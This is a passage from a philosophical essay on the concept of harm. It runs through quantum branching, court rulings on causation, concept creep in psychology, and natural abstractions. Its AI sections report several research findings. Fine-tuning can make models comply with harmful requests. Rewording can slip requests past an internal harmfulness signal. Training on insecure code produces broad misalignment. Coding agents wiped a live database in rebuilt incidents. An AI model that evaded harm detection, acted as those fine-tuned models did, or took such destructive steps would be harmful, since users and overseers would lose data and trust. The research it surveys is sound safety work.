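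The obvious response is to multiply each harm by the weight of its branch. If a death counts as 1, Shooter's act does 1/6 of a death's worth of harm, and a careful drive does perhaps a ten-millionth. These equal the expected harms in a single world with those probabilities, so an agent that minimises expected harm would not need to change its decisions if it learned that Everett was right.

But a woman dying in a branch of tiny weight suffers as much as she would in any other branch, and can't tell the branch's weight. If we count each death in full, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone becomes as bad as certain murder. Counting sufferers instead requires a number of branches, which according to Wallace doesn't exist. It would also make a headache next week worse than the same headache today, because the world will have split many more times by then.

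Deutsch and Wallace's argument concerns an agent's own bets, but the prize could be a stranger's survival instead of money for her. The assumption that splitting doesn't matter is harder to extend to other people. Someone deciding for herself may not mind having two successors with the same headache instead of one, but someone who cares about every sufferer might think that splitting a branch containing a person in agony creates a second person in agony. Whether suffering matters less in a low-weight branch therefore depends on a moral judgement about splitting, which doesn't follow from the Schrödinger equation.

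Another argument suggests that deaths in some branches don't matter at all. In a lecture published in 2004, David Lewis considered someone whose life depends on a quantum event. If Everett is right, she will have no experiences in the branches where she dies, so she should apparently expect to survive. Lewis found this frightening, because she should also expect to survive with worse and worse injuries. If he was right about what to expect, the sleeper had nothing to fear from Shooter's gun. But death harms people mainly by depriving them of the life they would have had, and they don't need to experience that loss to be harmed by it. In the branch where the gun fires, the sleeper loses decades of life. Vaidman thinks it would be wrong for him to play quantum Russian roulette for money, because the branches in which he is dead would have much more weight than those in which he is alive and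 rich.

A lottery also does something different if every outcome happens. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and six patients who will die without it. In a single world, a fair draw gives each patient a one-in-six chance and saves one of them. If a quantum device makes the draw, each patient survives in branches with a total weight of 1/6. Someone who thinks, as Price does, that distribution across branches matters could see this as sharing the drug, and so prefer it to giving the dose to the patient with the best prospects. Someone who considers only the weighted total will give the dose to that patient, as she would in a single world.

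### Comparing branches

The counterfactual account compares what happened to the sleeper with what would have happened if Shooter had not played. In *The Nature of Contingency* (2020), the philosopher Alastair Wilson proposes that possible worlds are Everett branches. If so, claims about what would have happened are claims about real branches, including some in which Shooter did not play. This gives the counterfactual account real outcomes to use in its comparison, but those outcomes usually differ from branch to branch. If a patient dies after taking a drug whose effect depends on a quantum event, she recovers without the drug in some of the nearest branches and dies in others, so no single branch is what would have happened to her.

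We could try to pair each branch in which a patient takes a drug with one in which she doesn't. If the drug is useless and the recovery rate is 50% either way, pairing branches at random would count her as harmed in 25% of pairs, as Watson and Beckers' models imply. Pairing recoveries with recoveries would count her as harmed in none. Everett's theory gives no reason to prefer either method.

We can compare the total weights of outcomes without pairing individual branches. The patient recovers in half the branches by weight with or without the pill, so the pill isn't harmful. The sleeper survives in virtually all branches if Shooter doesn't fire, but in only 5/6 of them by weight if she does, so firing is harmful. This is Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist definition, which compares average outcomes, with weights in place of probabilities. It also makes Shooter's act harmful in the branch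 where the sleeper wakes up unhurt. Finkelstein and Placani wanted to say this about risk but struggled to justify it in a single world.

Whether this harms the woman who wakes up depends on how we describe the split. We could say that one sleeper became two people and Shooter killed one of them. The act was then bad for the original sleeper because it cut short one of her futures. Or we could say, as Wilson does, that branches are separate worlds that match exactly until they differ, so there were different sleepers all along, and Shooter killed some and left the others untouched. Both descriptions fit the same equations, so she could not learn from any further discovery about atoms whether Shooter had harmed her or only her counterparts.

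## How has the law kept harm and causation workable as science advanced?

Judges have to decide whether one person harmed another even though philosophers disagree about what harm is. When someone sues for compensation, a court usually asks two questions about causation. The first is whether the defendant's act was a factual cause of the injury, which judges normally decide by asking whether the injury would have happened without the act (the but-for test). The second is whether the injury is closely enough connected to the act. Courts need the second question because the but-for test counts too many things as causes. For example, a drunk driver's crash would not have happened if his parents had never met.

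Many courts answer the second question by asking whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of injury. Others ask whether the injury was one of the risks that made the act careless. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding on a wharf set it alight. The wharf's owners lost their claim in 1961 because the judges found that the ship's crew could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The owners of two other ships sued over the same fire and won in 1966 because their evidence showed that a competent engineer would have seen a small risk of fire.

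Claimants only have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not. This lets courts decide many cases without scientific certainty, but the but-for test still fails in several kinds of case, so courts have made new rules for them.

### Fires that merge

In the early twentieth century, American courts heard cases in which a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned someone's property. If either fire alone would have been enough, neither passes the but-for test, because the property would have burned without it. In 1920 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Other courts adopted similar "substantial factor" tests, which gave sensible results but left juries to decide what "substantial" meant.

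In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome. The railway's fire, the wind and the dry grass were together enough to burn the property, and the wind and grass alone were not. The test also covers pollution. Suppose seven factories each put one unit of waste into a river, and five units are enough to kill the fish. The fish would have died even if any one factory had released nothing, but each factory is still a cause because its unit is a necessary part of some set of five.

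The results of Wright's test depend on how detailed the model is, as those of the formal definitions do. The test counts both the shut valve and the frost as causes of the cold flat in the small model, but only the valve in the larger one, because there the frost had no water to freeze.

### Careless hunters and untraceable pills

In the Supreme Court of California case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail both carelessly fired towards their companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each man had a 50% chance of being responsible, so the victim couldn't show that either had more likely than not injured him. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not done it, because otherwise both would escape liability and the victim would get nothing. The rule changed who loses when the cause is unknown, but not what counts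 as a cause.

The same court faced a harder problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court refused to apply the hunters' rule directly, because the company that made the pills might not be among the five still in the case. It held that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each would owe a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it could show that it had not made the pills. One company had already left the case by proving that it began making DES only after she was born.

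The majority argued that each company would end up paying for roughly the damage its own pills had done. Suppose a company sold 10% of the drug, and 1,000 injured daughters each win $1 million. The company would pay each of them $100,000, or $100 million in all, about what it would owe if the courts could identify the 100 or so women it had injured. But in any one case, there is a 90% chance that another company's pills caused the injury. Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company could have to pay even though it very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury.

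### Asbestos at several workplaces

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that is nearly always caused by asbestos and usually appears decades after exposure. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the victims had worked for several employers who carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Medical science couldn't show whether one fibre or many had caused the disease, or which employer was responsible for them. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed the claims against any employer who had materially increased the risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer who had not caused the disease, but thought it worse to leave the victims without compensation.

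The courts then had to decide how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a majority of the House of Lords held that each employer owed only its share, and Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the damage each employer had done was to create a risk. In one of the three appeals, two insolvent shipbuilders accounted for 83.22% of the time that a Mr Patterson had been exposed to asbestos. If shares were based on length of exposure, his family could recover only about 17% of their damages from the solvent firms. Within three months, Parliament made each liable employer responsible for the whole of the damage in mesothelioma cases.

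The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) shows the effect of combining these rules. Enid Costello's work in a factory had raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 cases per million, the risk from asbestos in the general environment, to 28.39. On those figures, there is about a 15% chance (4.39 out of 28.39) that she would not have fallen ill without the factory's asbestos. The trial judge dismissed the claim because her work had not doubled her risk, which is roughly what it takes to make an exposure the more probable cause. The higher courts held her employer liable for all of the damage.

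Lord Phillips wrote in the same judgment that judges had adopted the special rule because of ignorance about how the disease starts, and that courts could return to the ordinary test if medicine advanced far enough. Scientific findings could also change which cases the rule covers. In an earlier case, a premature baby went blind after a doctor negligently gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could also have caused the blindness, and the House of Lords held that the increased risk was not enough to prove causation. Lord Hoffmann later explained in *Barker* that the rule applies only if the rival causes work by the same mechanism. If researchers found that two kinds of dust damage cells in the same way, more victims could presumably use the rule, even though their exposure had not changed.

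### Lost chances

A boy of 13 fell out of a tree and injured his hip, and a hospital negligently took five days to diagnose the injury. He was left with a permanent disability. There was a 75% chance that the disability had been inevitable from the moment he fell, and a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have prevented it. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the full damages for his lost chance. The House of Lords reversed this in 1987, as the UK Supreme Court recounts. The judges reasoned that whether his hip could be saved was already settled by the time he reached hospital, and that it probably could not be. This assumes that healing isn't itself a matter of chance. If it is, the delay took a real chance of recovery from him.

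The ordinary rule can also let a careless doctor escape liability every time. Suppose late diagnosis cuts survival from 40% to 20%. Of every 100 patients, 80 die, and 60 of them would have died anyway. Each family can prove only a 25% chance that the delay caused the death, so none wins, although the delay caused 20 deaths. Several American states therefore let patients recover damages for a lost chance. The Washington Supreme Court did so in 1983 in the case of a man whose chance of surviving cancer had fallen from 39% to 25%.

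The House of Lords narrowly rejected claims for the lost chance of a better medical outcome in 2005. Little more than a year later, in *Barker*, it treated the risk of mesothelioma from asbestos exposure as the damage, but a worker could still claim only if he developed the disease.

### Claims about being born

Courts faced the non-identity problem in "wrongful life" suits, in which a disabled child claims that the parents would have avoided or ended the pregnancy if a doctor had not been careless. In 1982 the English Court of Appeal rejected such a claim by a girl whose mother had caught rubella while pregnant, reasoning that judges could not compare a disabled life with no life at all.

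In 1982, the California Supreme Court considered a girl born deaf after a specialist had failed to detect her older sister's hereditary deafness. It allowed her to recover the extra costs of treatment and teaching, but not general damages for having been born with the condition. This compromise is practical but puzzling in theory, because without the mistake she would not have existed and so would have had no costs. In 2000, France's highest civil court allowed a disabled child to claim compensation, and in 2002 the French parliament barred claims for the harm of being born. All these judges knew that the child would not otherwise have existed, but they disagreed about what followed from that.

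### Climate change in court

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake fed by melting glaciers. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for about €17,000, or 0.38% of the cost of protecting the house from a flood, because RWE had produced about that share of the world's industrial emissions. A court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. The higher court in Hamm let the case proceed, visited Huaraz with its experts, and dismissed the claim in May 2025.

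The Hamm judges nevertheless accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, they found that the emissions passed the but-for test on the facts Lliuya alleged. They also had to decide whether the chain of events was too extraordinary to count, which is German law's version of the second question. They held that a company of this size could have known since the mid-1960s that burning coal contributed to melting glaciers, and that it had a duty to keep up with the science. What counted as foreseeable therefore changed with research, including research the company's managers may never have read.

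*Haftung für globale Emissionen?*, a note by the German parliament's research service, reports that the Essen court considered RWE's share too small and the Hamm court considered it significant. The Hamm judges compared it with the shares of other emitters instead of with the world total. The estimate had fallen from 0.47% to 0.38% by the time they found it significant. Better measurement of emissions could not have settled which comparison to make.

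Lliuya lost his case against RWE because the court's experts put the risk of a flood reaching his house at 1% over 30 years. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *A German Court Goes Green?* (2025) that the court's remarks on liability are therefore not binding. RWE's *Hamm Higher Regional Court rejects Peruvian plaintiff's appeal as unfounded* (2025) stresses that the judges saw no reason to investigate whether the company's emissions had caused the danger, because the risk was so small.

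In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations on climate change. It kept its usual requirement of a sufficiently direct and certain link between a wrongful act and an injury, and it separated the question of whether climate change caused a particular event from the question of how far a particular state is responsible for the damage. The court thought the link was harder to establish than with local pollution, but not impossible. Attribution science, which estimates how much climate change increased an event's likelihood or severity, can help answer the first question, but the second also requires a rule for dividing responsibility.

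### Rules written in advance

Legislators have also made causation easier to prove for complex products. The European Union's revised product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI systems. If a claimant shows that a product was defective and that the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. The directive also adds medically recognised psychological damage and the loss or corruption of personal data to the list of harms.

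Rules for the most advanced AI models often set a numerical threshold for harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The reviewers needed such a figure to assess Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm. DeepMind had left "severe harm" undefined, saying that society should decide where to draw the line, but it did say that a fatal crash by a self-driving car would not count, because fatal crashes happen regularly.

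The reviewers defined severe harm as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Their example of severe harm without stealth was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million through faulty code in 2012, but that loss falls below their own threshold. A numerical threshold is easy to apply, and no discovery about causation will change it. But it excludes a thousand separate incidents that each kill one person, and someone must still decide which deaths the model caused.

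### Common sense or policy?

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that judges mostly apply the causal principles of ordinary life. On their account, a later deliberate act or an extraordinary coincidence usually breaks the link between an earlier act and an injury. If one man drops a cigarette in dry bracken and another pours petrol on the dying flames, people say the second man caused the forest fire. American legal realists such as Leon Green had argued in the 1920s that when judges discussed how close a cause had to be, they were really deciding who ought to pay.

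The asbestos and DES judgments support the realists, because the judges openly gave policy reasons. Lord Bingham weighed one injustice against another, and the California majority observed that manufacturers could insure against the cost and spread it among their customers. But judges treated these rules as exceptions and kept the but-for test for ordinary claims. The California majority also argued that under its rule each company would pay for about as much injury as it had caused, an argument that makes sense only if "caused" keeps its usual meaning.

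The new rules were not corrections by the test used for the physicians who bled their patients. The seven California judges in the DES case had the same facts but divided four to three, and no medical discovery would have obliged the dissenters to change their minds. The concept of injury was more stable. Nobody in these cases disputed that cancer or a shot in the eye was a harm, though the wrongful-life suits show that people can also disagree about what counts as an injury.

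The law could change its tests without losing the concept partly because judges had to publish their reasons and others could overrule them, as Parliament did after *Barker*. An AI system that began to count a 15% chance of having caused an illness as having caused it would be making a choice like the one British judges and legislators made about asbestos, but nobody could overrule that choice unless the system's designers could see the change and reverse it.

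## Has the concept of harm held still in people and in language models?

People can change how they use a word without noticing. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, argued that psychology's words for harm have shifted in this way for decades. He examined abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. All six had spread to new kinds of case, which he calls horizontal creep, and to milder cases, which he calls vertical creep.

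*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the meaning of "bullying" has broadened since the 1970s, when psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word now also applies to adults in workplaces, to shunning and online abuse, and to acts that are unintentional, happen only once, or target someone of equal or greater power.

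A concept can widen because people learn something, come to care about different things, or lower the threshold for using the word. A psychologist from the 1970s who learned about online abuse could have called it bullying by her own standard. But she could have known everything about an unintended slight and still denied that it was bullying, so dropping the requirement that bullying be intentional changed the standard.

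### What the archives show

Researchers have looked for concept creep in large collections of text. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam trained language-analysis programs on abstracts from psychology journals published between 1980 and 2019, and found that "addiction" had spread from physical dependence on a substance to psychological dependence on gaming and the internet. In *The Semantic Inflation of 'Trauma' in Psychology*, Baes, Vylomova and colleagues measured vertical creep in 825,628 abstracts and found that "trauma" had come to be used in less severe contexts.

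One measure of the severity of "trauma" adds two ratings for each word that appears near it, one for how unpleasant the nearby word is and one for how emotionally intense it is. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, applied the same method to "anxiety" and "depression". They expected severity to fall, but it rose for both words, in psychology abstracts and in general American writing. In the abstracts, "disorder" and "symptom" had become more common near "anxiety", which suggests that authors were increasingly writing about anxiety as an illness.

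The method may therefore pick up changes of topic as well as changes of meaning. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* (Pisl, Bucur and Podina, 2025) tested this on the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles. It found no significant trend in severity for "trauma" or "anxiety". Severity rose for "depression", but the trend was no longer significant after controlling for how much each text was about mental health.

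Diagnostic manuals provide a cleaner test, because clinicians can apply the old and new criteria to the same patients. Haslam and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of such studies found no general loosening of criteria between the American manuals of 1980 and 2013, although some diagnoses did expand, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. So the evidence for creep is good for some words and poor for others, and there is weaker evidence that concepts have spread to milder cases than that they have spread to new kinds of case.

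The causes are harder to establish. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular explanations: that societies have become aware of harms they used to ignore, a view often associated with the political left, and that people have become over-sensitive, a view often associated with the right. Haslam thinks that creep partly reflects a liberal moral agenda and growing sensitivity to harm. In support of this, people who define bullying broadly also tend to define trauma and prejudice broadly. Caring more about harm in general would have that effect, but learning more about bullying wouldn't obviously do so. Knowledge has probably contributed too, since evidence that neglect damages children is a good reason to count it as abuse.

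### When harms become rare

Haslam also suggested that people may have applied the old words to milder cases because severe ones had become less common. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) tested a mechanism of this kind in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some of the students, and those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

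The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer and when they paid participants to stay consistent. It reversed when blue dots became more common. In other experiments, people who saw fewer threatening faces began to judge neutral ones as threatening, and people reviewing research proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones once clearly unethical ones became rare.

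The participants hadn't learned anything new about colours or research ethics. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that people remained about equally good at telling blue from purple, and that only their threshold for calling a dot blue had moved. When people learned after each dot whether they had been right, the effect reversed, and they called fewer dots blue as blue became rare.

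Something similar may happen to people who rate AI outputs. As systems improve, harmful outputs become rarer, and raters without feedback may begin to mark borderline outputs as harmful. A system trained on those ratings would learn a wider concept of harm, even though nobody had discovered new harms.

A machine's threshold may move the other way. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network with a short-term memory on a similar task. When one category became rare, the network was right about 99% of the items it put in that category, but it missed 39% of the items that belonged there. We should expect this from a system trained to minimise errors, because the common category is usually the safer guess. If harm became rare, such a system would tend to overlook it. But the network was far simpler than a language model, so this is only weak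 evidence about how larger systems behave.

### Does every wrong need a victim?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think harm is central to all moral judgment. In their theory, people compare an act with a mental template in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and the better the act fits, the more immoral it seems. Jonathan Haidt and others, who developed moral foundations theory, think instead that people have several separate moral concerns, including harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

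Haidt's best-known example is a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception, and don't regret it. Many people say this is wrong and don't change their minds even when they can't identify a victim. Gray and Schein reply that people do perceive harm in such cases, even though the story rules it out. In experiments they published with Adrian Ward in 2014, people who had to answer quickly were more likely to see victims in supposedly harmless wrongs. This counts against the idea that people invent victims afterwards to justify their judgments.

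If Gray and Schein are right, perceptions of harm depend partly on what people already condemn. Someone whose values changed, so that they no longer thought the siblings did wrong, might also stop thinking the siblings were harmed, without learning any new fact about them. Haslam and colleagues report that, of the five moral foundations, only harm had language that became steeply more prominent in English-language books from about 1980. That shows a change in how people write about morality, but word counts can't show whether people also understand loyalty or purity in terms of harm.

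### Harmfulness and refusal

Language models learn from text in which the meanings of these words are shifting, and their developers' vocabulary may be shifting too. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has come to cover milder cases and new kinds of cases.

Researchers can look inside a model to see how it classifies a request. A model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and a concept may correspond to a direction in the space of such lists. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three open models. They took the list at the end of each user's request and subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. They found a refusal direction similarly, by comparing refused and accepted requests at the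 end of the whole prompt, after the standard text that follows the request.

Pushing a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make it refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the correct answer is "No". Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect whether the model classifies a request as harmful, and the refusal direction how it replies.

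The researchers then trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness scores barely changed. The training seems to have affected how the models responded to harmful requests but not what they classified as harmful. This result calls for caution because the researchers produced the training replies by suppressing refusal, so the examples may have been especially likely to affect only refusal.

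The internal score is also less reliable than this result suggests. Among harmful requests that the models had accepted without any special training, it classified 94% as harmful in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen 2. Many of the mistakes in Llama 3 and Qwen 2 were therefore failures to recognize the request as harmful. Persuasive rewording could also make a harmful request score as harmless.

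It is also unclear how much of the ordinary concept of harm the direction represents. The researchers derived it from collections of requests that other people had labelled harmful, and didn't test it on cases of preemption or cases involving people who would not otherwise exist. They also found that the direction differs between categories of risk, so these models may have several related concepts for which English has one word.

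### When narrow training spreads

Other kinds of training have much wider effects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone can't explain it.

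*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarises later work in which researchers produced the same effect with training data about medicine, finance and extreme sports. They also found similar directions inside separately trained models, and could suppress harmful behaviour across models. Insecure code and reckless medical advice have little in common except that both can hurt the people who rely on them. If training on either pushes a model in the same direction, the model must in some way treat them as alike.

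But they may share a disposition to act badly rather than a concept of harm. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk. A model that became generally harmful would also need some way to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, so its concept of harm could survive while its behaviour reversed. It is also unclear whether the same components cause the behaviour in each model. Even if they do, that might not show a shared concept, because models can use substantially overlapping components for quite different tasks.

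### A fact and its consequence

An agent can have an adequate concept of harm and still fail to see that it applies. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents in which AI agents had caused damage, and ran five current models on them offline. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the rebuilt version, an agent has to fix a bug, and the program's tests use the same database as the live site. If the agent runs the tests to check its work, it wipes 1,206 customer-facing records.

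For each model, the researchers chose the incidents it had repeated most often and added a note after every tool output. In the database case, the note that included the consequence said that the tests drop the live database.

| Note | Sessions that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98%, depending on the model |
| Neutral, of the same length as the last note | 83–98% |
| The hazard only | 58–82% |
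| The hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

Knowing the fact helped all the models somewhat, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still caused harm in 58% of sessions until the note spelled out the consequence. It then mostly avoided the harm, as it would if it already counted destroying the records as harmful, so it seems to have fallen short in applying the concept. In the formula of Richens and colleagues, spelling out the consequence would have corrected the probabilities of the outcomes without changing their utilities. The researchers also examined 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, a tool output had already shown the hazard, but in none did the agent mention it in its own text before acting.

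This explanation doesn't cover every model. When the researchers replayed the harmful steps with a warning immediately before them, Gemini 3.5 Flash still took the step in 15 of 49 sessions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 22 of 49. They may have given too little weight to the damage or too much to the user's task, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The note about consequences may also have worked partly as a hint to stop, since the neutral note matched its length but not its alarming content.

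### Do models agree about harm?

If the concept of harm were becoming more settled, we might expect newer models to agree more with one another and with people about what is harmful. Direct measurements of this are scarce. The omission bias study described earlier found less of the bias in larger models, but it covers only one kind of judgment. In Wang and colleagues' tests of behaviour, all five models caused harm in 18 of the 108 rebuilt incidents, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, and differences between models only 2%.

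Models from four companies therefore tended to fail in the same places. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on a subset of the incidents, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. But a model can cause less harm because it predicts consequences better, even if its concept of harm stays the same.

Even if models did come to agree, that would be weak evidence that they were right, because they could have learned the same mistakes from the same text. Five models trained only on the medical books of 1750 would probably all recommend bleeding the sick. If five models each misjudge one act in ten and their errors are independent, all five will misjudge the same act only once in 100,000 acts. If they all learned the same mistakes, that will happen once in ten acts.

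## Would more capable systems converge on the concept of harm?

Language models might come to agree about harm only because they learn from the same text. Their agreement would be more significant if the structure of the world led any good enough predictor to learn certain concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that it does.

The natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. First, a summary much shorter than a full description of a system captures everything about it that matters far away. A resistor contains an enormous number of moving molecules, but the rest of the circuit depends only on its resistance, because noise in the wires wipes out the other details. Second, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and these are the concepts people ordinarily use. If so, anything that has to predict the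 circuit will represent resistance, whatever its goals are.

Wentworth also thinks natural abstractions are discrete. In the online discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he uses this to explain how people learn a word from a few examples. On his view, someone who has never seen snow may lack the concept, but two people who have the concept can't have slightly different versions of it. He adds that when people learned that trees are made of cells, they didn't conclude that most of the things they had called trees were something else.

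### Concepts that other minds can recover

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about part of this. A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

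- **Mediation:** Once we know the latent, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one portion gives us almost no help in predicting those in a distant portion.

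Suppose that Alice's and Bob's latents both meet the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, it is information that they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ itself meets the mediation condition: once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

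The first half of the proof needs only redundancy on Alice's side. Suppose she tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two answers nearly always agree. Someone who has seen the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, Bob, who knows only the coin's bias, then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer. So a useful test for harm is whether separate pieces of evidence would each reveal it.

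The theorem is weaker than the hypothesis. Bob might be able to work out Alice's latent without using it, for example if his own latent is just the raw data. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that the two agents already make the same predictions, but a better model usually makes different ones. Wentworth and Lorell therefore apply it to scientific progress only where the old theory predicted correctly.

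### Clusters with a mechanism behind them

Philosophers have long discussed a similar idea, natural kinds, which are categories that reflect how the world is divided up. Richard Boyd proposed that many of these are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Tigers tend to have stripes, claws and a taste for meat because they inherit them from common ancestors. A tiger can lack any one of these, but someone who sees a few of them can expect the rest. Jade is not a cluster of this sort, because the name covers two minerals and no single mechanism produces both.

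Boyd's kinds can have vague edges, which fits harm better than Wentworth's gaps do. Pain, damaged tissue, fear, lost income and complaints often occur together. In bodily harm, a mechanism links some of these, since animals evolved to feel pain when something damages their tissue. But a broken leg and a stolen inheritance have little in common physically, and are connected because both matter to the person who suffers them.

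### Carrying a goal into a new model

A system might learn a better model of the world and still have a goal that its designers wrote in terms of the old one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. When it learns quantum physics, where atoms are no longer basic objects, its goal may no longer have a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

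Designers could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world rather than the agent's inputs, which the agent might manipulate. Designers could also stop the agent from forming new concepts, but *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) asks whether this would limit what the agent could learn.

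De Blanc instead translates the goal. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probabilities of the old states t that it might correspond to. The utility of the new state is then an average:

U_new(s) = sum over t of φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

A program finds φ together with a map in the opposite direction. It searches for the pair that lets each model best simulate the other, both in how states change after each action and in what the agent will see.

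In his test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends to the old ends, and the middle square about equally to the two old middle squares. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other square scored 0, which is what most people would expect.

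The translation would work less well for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, the new middle square would be worth about 0.5, though nobody had decided that it was half as good.

The formula leads to two larger losses. Because each new utility is an average of old ones, no new state can be rated worse than the worst old one. If the worst state in an agent's old model was a kitchen full of toxic refrigerant, the agent could not give the loss of the ozone layer a lower utility. The map can also erase new distinctions. Suppose a hospital system represents all unresponsive patients with one state, and a better model shows that some of them are awake but paralysed. If both groups map to the old state, they get the same utility, although most people would think the discovery mattered a great deal.

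De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it works only for small models with a finite list of states. Stuart Armstrong, who works on extending concepts to new situations, says in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that it may be unclear what to do after an extreme change of ontology.

### Taking harm apart

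Little or no published work seems to apply the natural abstraction hypothesis to harm. Harm also has several components, and a good predictor might need only some of them.

Death comes closest to being a natural latent. A stopped pulse, a cold body, unopened post and an unanswered phone are each evidence of it, and anyone predicting what will happen to a person needs to know whether that person is alive. But the boundary of the concept moved when hospitals began to use mechanical ventilators, because a patient's heart could now keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. People had to decide whether such a patient was dead. A better predictor would track the heart and the brain separately, and would need to know what people decided only to predict what doctors and courts would do.

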